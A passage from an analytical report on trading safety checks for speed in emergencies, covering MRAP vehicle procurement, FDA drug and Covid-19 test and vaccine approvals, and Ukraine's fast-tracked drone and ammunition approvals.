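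The programme set few requirements and used only proven technology, which removed most of the development stage. It gave contracts to nine manufacturers and promised to buy at least four vehicles from each for testing, so it did not depend on one factory or one successful design. If each design had an even chance of passing, independently of the others, a programme with a single design would fail half the time, but at least four of nine designs would pass about 75 percent of the time. The drawback was a mixed fleet that needed different spare parts and training.

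The Pentagon also overlapped testing with production. It based larger orders on how well each vehicle survived attack, how safely it drove and whether the manufacturer could build it in quantity. Full operational tests continued while factories were delivering vehicles. Government staff installed radios and other equipment after delivery, so manufacturers did not have to wait for it.

By May 2008 manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles. In July, 17 months after the programme began, testing was nearly complete and orders stood at 14,173. The Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* reports that the developmental, live-fire and operational tests of all six vehicle types ended in fiscal year 2008. If production had waited for the last test, troops would have had none of the 9,121 vehicles by then. By not waiting, the Pentagon accepted the risk of having to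 rebuild thousands of them.

### Rollovers and power lines

The MRAP's height and weight protected its crew from bombs but made it more likely to tip over. According to CBS News, Brigadier General Michael Brogan, who managed the programme, told the Associated Press that the design gave up the low centre of gravity that keeps a vehicle stable. Some Iraqi roads and bridges could not support the weight, and soft road edges collapsed in the spring rains. The tall vehicles also caught on low power lines, which gave some soldiers electric shocks.

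By mid-2008, with almost 10,000 MRAPs in the region, the military had recorded 78 accidents, of which 43 involved rollovers and 5 caused deaths. *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, called the 78 an accident rate, but it is only a count.

Monthly rollovers fell from 10 in April to 6 in May and 3 in June. If about 215 vehicles arrived each week, as they did that summer, the rate fell from roughly 1.3 rollovers per 1,000 vehicles in April to 0.3 in June. Better training may have helped, but the rainy season was ending too. Chance may also have contributed because the numbers are so small, especially since April was the worst month on record.

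MRAPs probably rolled over more often per vehicle than Humvees. The Army recorded 819 Humvee rollovers worldwide between October 1991 and May 2013, or about 38 a year, while the much smaller MRAP fleet had 43 in its first year or so of large-scale use. The comparison is rough, because roads in Iraq were unusually bad and the two counts may have different reporting thresholds. Humvees are still involved in most rollovers of American military vehicles, according to New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024).

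Postponing the operational tests probably did not cause most of these accidents, because the vehicle's shape made it unstable and finishing every test first would not have changed that. Earlier trials on roads like those in Iraq might have led to better training sooner. The military later sent simulators to Afghanistan to teach troops how to escape from an overturned MRAP. DVIDS's *MRAP rollover training simulator saves lives* reports that one instructor credited the simulators with an 80 percent improvement in gunners' survival, but it gives no data for this figure.

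### How many lives the vehicles saved

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in Humvees, according to Breaking Defense (2012). His figure makes sense only as a comparison of the risk of death, because taken literally it would mean that at most 7 percent of troops in Humvees survived a blast. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gives a casualty rate, counting both dead and injured, of 22 percent for armoured Humvees, 15 percent for Abrams tanks and 6 percent for MRAPs.

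The MRAP programme office estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives. That is about six times the number of American troops who had died from all causes in both wars by 2012. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan objected that the office had assumed everyone in an attacked MRAP would have died in another vehicle. Most attacks on vehicles killed nobody, even before the MRAP arrived.

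In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), Rohlfs and Sullivan used restricted military data to examine how deaths changed as the Army replaced its vehicles. Replacing lightly protected vehicles with armoured Humvees reduced deaths in infantry units, at a cost of between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, the threshold they used for good value. Replacing armoured Humvees with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths further. An MRAP cost about $600,000, roughly three times as much as an armoured Humvee, according to their essay as quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*.

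The programme office reacted sharply. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had publicly accused the service of delaying the vehicles, argued in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013) that the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan had not considered what killed each soldier or compared how well the vehicles survived attacks. Rohlfs and Sullivan defended their work in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013).

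The two sides partly measured different things. The official casualty rates cover people in vehicles that were attacked. They can show that an MRAP protects its occupants better than a Humvee does, but they may mislead if the two vehicles faced different bombs on different roads. Rohlfs and Sullivan asked whether units with more MRAPs lost fewer soldiers overall. That total includes soldiers killed on foot, whom no vehicle could protect, and would also reflect any change in the enemy's tactics.

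Most MRAPs reached Iraq from late 2007, when violence there was falling quickly, so fewer deaths remained to prevent and any benefit was harder to detect. A small measured effect is therefore compatible with a real improvement in protection. The evidence supports the claim that MRAPs protected crews better in a blast, but not the claim that they saved close to 40,000 lives. It is also unclear how much the Pentagon's haste achieved, because the benefit of early delivery depends on how much better MRAPs were than the armoured Humvees already in use.

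### Postponed checks and forgotten checks

Managers of the MRAP programme needed results from the postponed tests to decide what to order next, and the Pentagon's test office publicly reported which tests had finished. When the Falklands War ended after ten weeks, so did the pressure that had brought engineers, test pilots and money together to work on the Nimrod. The aircraft kept its new equipment, but no purchase or deployment depended on anyone going back to study the hazard.

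The length of the delay matters because small risks accumulate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault gave a fleet a 3 percent chance of losing an aircraft each year. Over a ten-week war the risk would be about 0.6 percent, which a commander might reasonably accept. Over the 24 years between the first refuelling and the loss of XV230, it would reach 52 percent. A decision that was sensible in April 1982 therefore did not justify leaving the hazard alone for decades.

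A deadline alone would not have been enough. The permanent installation of 1989 and the safety case of 2001 to 2005 were both natural occasions to do the missing analysis, and the safety case produced a signed set of documents. A postponed check protects people only if somebody competent carries it out and the result can stop the equipment from being used. One way to arrange this is to give an urgent clearance an expiry date. Crews then lose the equipment if nobody does the check, so they have a reason to ask for the check. Under an open-ended clearance, the equipment stays in use, and the people who fly with it may never learn that a check is missing.

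The two cases are only partly comparable. The MRAP's main danger, a bomb under the hull, was easy to reproduce on a test range, while the Nimrod's depended on an unusual combination of overfilling, airflow and heat. The Nimrod was also in service far longer, so hidden faults had more time to emerge. Many MRAPs left service within a few years, so we cannot conclude from the programme's good record that its tests would have caught a hazard that takes decades to cause an accident.

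## Faster drug approval after AIDS, and emergency rules in Covid-19

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried most ways of speeding up review. After the AIDS epidemic it hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. For most of February 2020 it kept hospital laboratories from using their own tests for the Covid-19 virus, but it then let companies sell antibody tests that nobody in government had reviewed. Later that year it authorised vaccines whose makers had begun production during trials. The products differ too much for a strict comparison, but the same agency oversaw all of them.

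### AIDS and the 1992 law

AIDS patients in the 1980s were dying while promising drugs went through trials and review, and in October 1988 about a thousand activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access. The agency could already move fast when the evidence was strong. In March 1987 it had approved zidovudine (AZT), the first AIDS drug, within four months of receiving the application. Monitors had stopped the main trial early because 19 of 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of 145 on the drug. The short trial left open whether people without symptoms should take AZT. A much longer European trial, Concorde, found in 1994 that starting early did not help them live longer.

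In 1992 the FDA adopted a rule called accelerated approval. It let a drug for a serious illness reach patients based on a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as a count of immune cells, but required its maker to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The rule postponed this check, and some companies were slow to complete it. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In December 2022 Congress authorized the agency to require that the later trial be under way before approval.

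Congress also dealt with the queue in 1992, through the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies paid a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire several hundred more staff. In return, the agency agreed to decide on 90 percent of applications by a target date, initially 12 months for a standard application and 6 for a priority one. Congress cut the standard time to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), and critics charged that the fees made the agency too dependent on the companies it regulated. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

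Hiring more reviewers can speed up approval without removing review. If a file takes one person 24 months to review, two people need about a year and four need about six months, but the whole file still gets read. The company also still has to run the same trials. A deadline is riskier because, with too few staff, it can arrive before they finish the review. The 1992 law added both reviewers and deadlines, so its effect on safety depends on whether the new staff kept up with the new deadlines.

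### Approvals close to the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for signs of that pressure with the physician Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan Zucker. They collected approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the law took effect, approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. The researchers then compared the later safety record of drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with that of all other drugs. They counted a drug as having a problem if the FDA later withdrew it or added a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label.

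Carpenter and his colleagues published their study in March 2008, reporting problems in 14 percent of drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines and 3 percent of the others. The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records also lacked many, and he put the raw data online. The corrected figures, for 1993 to 2005, were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three.

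Those percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and about 11 among the rest. If both groups had carried the same risk, the chance of 13 or more of the 24 falling in the smaller, near-deadline group would have been less than 1 percent. At the other drugs' rate, that group would have had four or five problem drugs, so the excess is eight or nine in 13 years.

Reviewers under pressure may have missed warning signs, or the drugs with the most troubling data may have taken longest to review. The second explanation does not easily account for the whole result, because the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. But it remains possible because drugs were not assigned to deadlines at random.

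Downing and colleagues (2017, JAMA) repeated the test on the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, counting withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety announcements. Seventy-one products, or 32 percent, had at least one. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved shortly before a deadline and 2.2 times as frequent among those with accelerated approval. They were less than half as frequent among products whose review took under 200 days.

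That last result counts against the view that a fast review is a careless one. The quickest reviews were probably of the clearest files, so speed itself may not have made those drugs safer. But both studies linked the problems to approvals near the deadline, and a regulator could move the deadline for a difficult file or assign more staff to it without slowing the other reviews.

### Withdrawals and life-years

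Studies that counted only withdrawals found little change. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn before and after the law. The GAO reported in 2002 that the share was about 3.1 percent for drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent for those approved from 1993 to 2000. In Canada, which has its own regulator, *How safe are new drugs?* also found no difference in the share withdrawn across four five-year periods from 1990 to 2009.

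Withdrawals are too rare for this to be reassuring. If a regulator approves 100 drugs in a period and normally withdraws 3, doubling the risk would usually not produce a statistically significant increase, and the same is true of a fleet with three expected accidents. Counting withdrawals also leaves out drugs that injure many people but stay on sale with a stronger warning, which Carpenter's count included.

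Whether the law saved lives on balance depends on how much patients gained by getting drugs earlier. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated the value of faster access to consumers and companies and converted it into a gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It estimated the loss at no more than 56,000 life-years. This upper bound attributed every safety withdrawal since the law took effect to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped no one.

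On these numbers the gain was at least three times the loss. The margin is narrower in dollar terms. Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest benefit estimate is only slightly above the highest cost estimate.

Both calculations have weaknesses that favor the law. The life-years gained are inferred from the drugs' market value, not from records of patients living longer. The "extreme upper bound" on losses covers only withdrawn drugs and leaves out those that stayed in use with new warnings. The law still probably did more good than harm, since the omitted harms would have to be large to reverse a threefold margin. It is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the hiring using these estimates, because the law introduced both together.

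### Virus tests held back in February 2020

On 4 February 2020 the US health secretary declared that the new coronavirus justified emergency use of unapproved tests. This allowed the FDA to issue emergency use authorisations, which require a reasonable belief that a product may be effective, a lower standard than the "reasonable assurance" needed for ordinary approval. But the emergency made the rules stricter for some laboratories. Hospitals and universities often develop tests for use in their own laboratories, and the FDA normally lets them do so without its approval. In this emergency, as in six earlier ones, the FDA required authorisation for these tests because it feared that poor tests would undermine the response, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022).

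The FDA authorised one test that day, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a day after receiving the complete application. The CDC sent kits to 115 laboratories, and 26 public health laboratories had reported trouble with one component by 12 February. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacture had caused the failure, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). The authorisation had covered the design. Acceptance testing of sample kits by an outside laboratory before the CDC shipped the kits might have caught the bad batch.

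The FDA believed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the test. On 21 February the CDC told it that seven were. Three days later the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some laboratories use tests they had developed themselves, and on 29 February the agency agreed. A qualified laboratory could start testing once it had checked its own test and notified the FDA, and it had 15 business days to apply for authorisation.

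For 25 days, then, the country relied on one authorised test that most public health laboratories could not use. Delaying a test during an epidemic does more harm than delaying most products, because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, they increase 32-fold in 25 days. Earlier testing would not have prevented all of that growth, but health officials could not trace infections they had not detected.

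The authorisation rule caused only part of the delay. Developers also needed samples of the virus to check their tests. Of the 226 respondents to the inspector general's survey who had tried to get samples, 173 had some difficulty. The FDA told the GAO that no developer except the CDC had sent it a clinical data set before the end of February. However, many laboratories did not know they could apply, and others found the requirements too demanding to try. The FDA might have avoided much of the delay by authorising several tests in parallel, or by allowing the February exception when the CDC kits first failed.

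Letting laboratories start testing before FDA review increased supply, but quality suffered. Seven laboratories had begun within a week, and 245 had notified the FDA by 11 May. Of the first seven, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA found such problems in 82 of the 125 laboratory applications it analysed. It worked with the laboratories to correct them and refused several applications. Some of the problems were gaps in the evidence rather than faults in the tests, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the tests gave wrong results.

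The agency also relaxed its evidence requirements, authorising 59 tests that had been checked on "contrived" samples, made by adding viral material to human specimens. It then sent standard material to the developers of molecular tests, which detect the virus's genes, so that users could compare results. This kept some independent testing but moved it to after the tests were in use.

### Antibody tests sold without review

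Antibody tests check the blood for signs of a past infection but cannot diagnose a current one. The FDA wanted to save its reviewers for virus tests. On 16 March 2020 it allowed companies to sell antibody tests without authorisation if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and stated on each report that the FDA had not reviewed the test. Only laboratories qualified for complex work were supposed to use the tests.

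Thirty-seven manufacturers gave notice within two weeks and 164 by the end of April, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws*. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that established test makers were selling alongside firms whose other products included scar lotion. One company falsely claimed to have an authorisation. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed could diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97 percent, but the true figure was close to 20 percent.

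A test's specificity is the share of uninfected people it correctly reports as negative, and its sensitivity is the share of infected people it correctly reports as positive. Independent laboratories soon measured both on stored blood. *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance* (Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues, 2020) found specificities from 84.3 to 100 percent on samples taken before the pandemic. More than 20 days after symptoms began, the tests detected between 81.8 and 100 percent of infected patients. *Evaluation of serological lateral flow assays for severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus-2* covered 20 rapid tests available in April 2020, using 56 positive and 56 negative samples. Specificity was at least 92.6 percent, but sensitivity ranged from 33.9 to 94.6 percent, so the least sensitive test missed about two in three positive samples. Some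 of those samples came from patients only 10 days after symptoms began, when antibodies can still be scarce.

The accuracy of Covid-19 antibody tests still varied widely after the first rush. *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays* later reported specificities between 56 and 100 percent and sensitivities between 60.1 and 100 percent.

Modest errors matter a great deal when few people have been infected. If a share r of the population has had the virus, the chance that a positive result is correct is

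r × sensitivity ÷ [r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this formula to a test with 90 percent sensitivity.

| Specificity | 5% of people previously infected | 20% previously infected |
|---|---|---|
| 84.3% (the lowest that Whitman and colleagues found) | 23% | 59% |
| 95% | 49% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 98% |

In a town where one person in twenty had been infected, more than three-quarters of the positive results from the worst of those tests would have been wrong. People had a reason to act on a positive result, because politicians were presenting antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy and several governments considered "immunity passports". The evidence is about the defect rate. It is reasonable to infer that the defects led to illness, but nobody has measured how many people caught or spread the virus because they trusted a false result.

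On 4 May the FDA brought the requirement back. It gave commercial manufacturers 10 business days to apply for authorisation and set minimums of 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. Only 12 of the antibody tests had been through review by then. As the table shows, about half the positive results from a test that just met the new standard would still have been wrong in a town with few infections.

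The National Cancer Institute, a government research body, checked antibody tests for the FDA using 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without. Two-thirds of the tests it evaluated for authorisation lacked adequate performance data, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The panel of samples was small, so by the rule of three, a test with no false positives in the 80 samples could still have a false-positive rate of almost 4 percent. But the panel detected gross failures, which were the main problem that spring. If it had existed in March, it would have delayed each manufacturer only slightly.

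By July 2021 the FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list. Some had serious faults that the makers did not correct, and others were removed because the makers never applied, so 268 is not a count of bad tests. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the officials in charge of devices and tests, called their March policy "flawed". They wrote that, with hindsight, they would not have let antibody tests onto the market without review, according to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They also wanted the government to be able to evaluate tests itself before the next outbreak.

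Commercial makers of virus tests received nearly the same freedom on 16 March, except that they had to apply for authorisation within 15 business days. Most waited for authorisation anyway, perhaps because a test without it might not qualify for insurance payments or protection from lawsuits. Dropping the requirement did less damage where buyers and insurers still demanded authorisation.

The FDA had set no date for ending its exceptions. Officials told the GAO that by autumn 2020, when nearly 300 tests had been authorised, the risks of leaving unreviewed tests in use had begun to outweigh the benefits. Yet in September 2021, when 412 tests were authorised, another 370 were still on the market or free to enter it without a decision. One commercial antibody test had stayed on one of the FDA's lists of these tests for 359 days before the agency turned it down. The FDA began to close the lists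 in November 2021, and the GAO recommended that it decide in advance when such exceptions should start and stop.

The backlog was partly a staffing problem. The FDA tripled the number of people reviewing Covid-19 tests, from 60 in March 2020 to 180 a year later, largely by borrowing them from other work, which slowed that work down. Applications arrived at about 150 a month, compared with roughly 100 a year for similar tests in normal times. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent of them needed revision. The average time to a decision rose from 3 days to 65. Hiring works well when a backlog can be foreseen, as it could for drugs in the 1990s, but training reviewers in the middle of an epidemic is hard.

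### How vaccine makers saved time

Vaccine makers usually finish each step before paying for the next, because most candidates fail and a factory for a failed vaccine is worthless. In 2020 governments took over much of that financial risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid several companies to develop vaccines or bought doses in advance. It agreed to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised their vaccine. Companies could then run many of the steps at the same time.

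| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 | What the change put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small early trials | Finish and analyse one stage before starting the next | Stages ran together or followed with little gap | Volunteers, who received a less-studied vaccine |
| Large trial | Thousands to tens of thousands of people | 30,000 to 44,000 people | Nothing, since makers kept it |
| Manufacture | Expand production after the trial succeeds | Factories made doses while the trial ran | Money |
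| Regulatory review | Begins when the company files a complete application | FDA staff read parts of the file as they arrived | Reviewers' time |
| Safety follow-up | Usually at least six months | Half of the participants followed for two months or more before authorisation, with monitoring continuing | Late side effects |

Only the reform in the last row shortened a check before release. The FDA told companies in October 2020 to follow participants for a median of at least two months after the final dose, reasoning that most serious reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks. It also insisted on a large trial with clear evidence of protection, although the emergency law allowed less. Antibody tests had gone on sale under the same emergency powers with no government review.

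Pfizer and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July 2020. Each trial gave half its participants the vaccine and half a placebo, and waited for enough people to fall ill. Among about 43,500 participants in Pfizer's trial, there were 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of cases. Moderna's trial had 30,420 participants, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, so its vaccine prevented about 94 percent of cases. The high infection rate in autumn 2020 also made the trials much shorter, because cases accumulated quickly.

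Pfizer applied on 20 November and the FDA authorised its vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine a week later. Each company sent the FDA its own test results for every lot before shipping it. Officials had also relied on manufacturers' paperwork to clear vaccine lots in 1955, before the Cutter incident, but the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna contained no virus, so a manufacturing fault could not leave live virus in them.

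Overlapping development and production did waste money. Merck gave up both of its vaccine candidates in January 2021. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that workers at a Baltimore factory run by its contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, had contaminated its vaccine with ingredients from another company's product, spoiling up to 15 million doses. The government had paid to start production early but kept the checks on the product. The FDA had not yet authorised the factory, so none of the spoiled doses reached patients.

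### Rare harms found afterwards

About 22,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's one-dose vaccine in its main trial, and the FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021. On 13 April the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing its use because doctors had reported six cases of a dangerous combination, blood clots in the brain with a low platelet count, among about 6.8 million people vaccinated. All six were women between 18 and 48. Six cases were enough to cause concern because the combination is otherwise so rare, and European regulators had just described the same illness after a similar vaccine from AstraZeneca.

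The pause lasted ten days, during which health agencies told doctors how to recognise the illness and warned them that the usual treatment, the blood thinner heparin, could make it worse. Use of the vaccine then resumed with a warning. By spring 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases, or about 3 per million doses, and nine deaths, and the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

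No feasible trial would have found this harm. At 3 cases per million doses, a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people has about a 6 percent chance of including even one case. A trial ten times as large would still include none about half the time.

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was more common, mainly affecting young men after a second dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. In the United States, about 106 cases were reported per million second Pfizer doses in boys aged 16 and 17, or one in 9,400. Most patients recovered quickly, though some needed hospital care. A trial that vaccinated 1,000 boys of that age would have had about a 90 percent chance of recording no cases. Vaccinating about 28,000 would have raised the chance of recording at least one to 95 percent. Israeli and American doctors noticed the pattern in the spring of 2021. The CDC could compare the reports with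 the number of doses given and the normal rate of the illness, and check them against medical records from large health systems. The FDA added a warning in June, and in October Sweden and Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to young men.

Both illnesses usually began within about two weeks of an injection, so six months of follow-up instead of two would not have revealed them. The trials had too few people to detect them. Waiting would also have led to more deaths from Covid-19. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in The Lancet Infectious Diseases that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month, although the early months, when doses were scarce, contributed much less. The figure comes from a model and could be well off, but it would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude for the rare harms to outweigh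 the deaths from a four-month delay.

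## Ukraine since 2022: drones and ammunition approved at wartime speed

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine cut the official approval time for a new drone from as long as two years to ten days. In 2026 it also began buying drones based on the manufacturer's own certificate of quality, much as the FDA had briefly let companies vouch for their own antibody tests. Soldiers report many faulty drones, but Ukraine's best-documented defects were in mortar rounds, which government inspectors had approved at the factory.

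### Ten days for the paperwork

Ukrainian manufacturers normally have to register a product officially, a step called codification, before the state will buy it. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said that approving one or two drones had once taken up to two years, according to Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. In October 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, gave Ukrainska Pravda (2023) a lower figure. He said approval had taken up to several months because of long tests and unnecessary meetings, and now took a few days.

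The official limits were longer than that. The government set a limit of 20 days in November 2023, and the defence ministry cut it to 10 in May 2024 by removing duplicate document reviews, according to the ministry's *Only five documents*. The ten days cover only a commission's examination of a complete file. The manufacturer has to finish its tests beforehand, so getting a prototype to the front takes longer. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a study from the American research institute CSIS, estimates that the total time for approval and contracting fell from years to months, or to weeks for drones.

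The file must still include a test report confirming each characteristic the manufacturer declares. Manufacturers can run these tests themselves or, if they lack the means, ask to use a military range. Ukraine therefore requires developmental testing but not independent testing.

The government went further on 2 March 2026, the date given in World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). The table lists the earlier changes and those described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

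| Step | Earlier practice | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the state needs the product | Came before any technical evaluation | Dropped |
| Approving the technical specifications | The state customer approved them | The manufacturer approves them and the state registers them |
| Testing declared characteristics | Long tests and repeated reviews of documents | One test report, which the manufacturer can produce itself |
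| Demonstration trials of ammunition | Repeated for codification | No repeat if the state customer took part in earlier trials |
| Checking the quality of drones and tactical electronic warfare equipment | State oversight | The manufacturer's certificate is enough |
| Checking the quality of ammunition | Military inspectors at the factory | Kept |

Ukraine probably saved time without reducing safety when it stopped confirming that the army wanted a drone and stopped reviewing the same documents twice. Neither step tested whether the drone worked. The certificate rule is riskier because it removes the state's own check on what leaves the factory.

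Some drones do not go through codification. Military units can buy drones, jamming equipment and parts directly, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*. The online market of Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, also sells units uncodified products.

Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers at the start of the invasion and now has more than 500, according to Fedorov, who was defence minister by 2026. It can make over 8 million FPV (first-person view) drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). A pilot wearing video goggles usually flies these small, cheap aircraft straight into the target.

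### Faulty drones and jammed drones

Ukraine does not appear to publish a defect rate for its drones, so the available figures come from individual units, volunteers and manufacturers. The most useful are in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who served with an FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay reported that a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter. Of the flights, 43 percent ended in a hit and an explosion, and 10 percent in a hit without an explosion. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent.

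Applying those flight percentages to the three-quarters that could take off gives a rough account of what happened to every 100 drones.

| Outcome | Drones out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fault found before take-off | 25 |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | 8 |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 23 |
| Lost to other causes, such as friendly jammers, other drones' signals, dead batteries and crashes | 12 |
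| Hit the target and exploded | 32 |

This team therefore lost up to 33 of every 100 drones to defects, more than it lost to enemy jamming. The true figure may be a little lower, since a software update sometimes fixed a drone that would not fly. The figures also come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and jamming varies along the front.

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has also publicly accused warhead makers of systemic quality failures, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. He gave the example of a building that took six large drones to destroy when two should have been enough.

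Other estimates are much higher but count obsolete drones along with defective ones. Serhii Sternenko, who heads a large drone charity, claimed that up to 60 percent of the FPV drones bought by the state were unusable or needed major reworking (Haladei, 2025, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*). He published no data with the claim, and blamed deliveries that took one to six months and a General Staff that ordered the wrong models. The Third Separate Assault Brigade checks every drone it receives and modifies half of them, according to *We have to invest our own funds* (LB.ua, 2025). Many of those modifications replace a transmitter with one that works with a unit's frequencies and ground equipment.

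A battalion commander told LB.ua that out of 10,000 drones, a brigade might fly a hundred before the enemy found a countermeasure. The rest would then need new parts costing about 4,000 hryvnias per drone, for drones worth 20,000 to 25,000 each. These drones may have met every requirement when they were ordered. Slow approval makes this problem worse, so some of what soldiers call poor quality is a reason to approve drones faster.

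It is easier to tell a defect from jamming when a drone is fibre-optic, because the pilot steers it through a thin cable that unwinds in flight, and jammers can't block the signal. When one loses contact, the cable has probably broken, though that may be because the pilot snagged it on a tree. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

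The industry association NAUDI said in September 2026 that over half the cables broke in some models of fibre-optic drone, according to *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*. It complained that a tender for hundreds of thousands of these drones set no minimum cable strength. It also said that when manufacturers asked procurement officials which characteristics they would check on delivery, the officials answered "None." The Defence Procurement Agency, which buys weapons for the ministry, replied that codification covers the quality of the fibre, according to LB.ua's *АОЗ про тендер на дрони* (2026). But codification examines a model, so it cannot show whether the cable in a later batch is as good as the cable in the test samples.

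NAUDI's figure calls for caution because its members stood to lose orders to cheaper rivals. One manufacturer accused the agency of writing the tender around a particular product, and Sternenko accused that manufacturer of trying to wreck the tender, according to LB.ua's *Скандал навколо тендера на оптоволоконні дрони* (2026).

These numbers cannot show whether faster approval raised the defect rate, because there is no comparable rate from before the reforms. Many early FPV drones came from volunteers' home workshops and varied widely in quality, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. Security officials say that Ukraine's weapons standards are higher than Europe's and that foreign drones often fail Ukraine's tests, according to UNN's *Україна тестує зброю жорсткіше ніж Європа*. Even if the standards for new models are higher, bad batches could still go undetected.

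### The mortar rounds of 2024

Ammunition went through a much older system of checks. Military inspectors stationed at a factory first judge whether it can make what the state wants, then check its output before the state pays. If they miss a fault, the last official safeguard is a commander's complaint. ZN.UA's *Scandal With 120-mm Mines For Armed Forces* used official documents to show how this system approved a state-owned plant, which the article left unnamed for security reasons.

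In January 2024 an inspector warned that the plant depended on imported powder and explosives, needed trained staff and had not begun mass production of the standard M-12 fuze. The inspector still certified that the plant could make 300,000 rounds for 120 mm mortars a year. By 9 February the certified figure was 670,000. The procurement agency signed a contract on 14 February, and the inspectors did not mention the fuze problem in a later assurance.

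Rounds delivered in June caused no major trouble, but those delivered from September did. One unit fired 17 of the later rounds. One hit the target, nine fell up to 600 metres short, and seven did not explode, including three that never left the barrel. The crew then switched to another manufacturer's rounds and landed the second shot close to the target, so neither the mortar nor the crew caused the failures.

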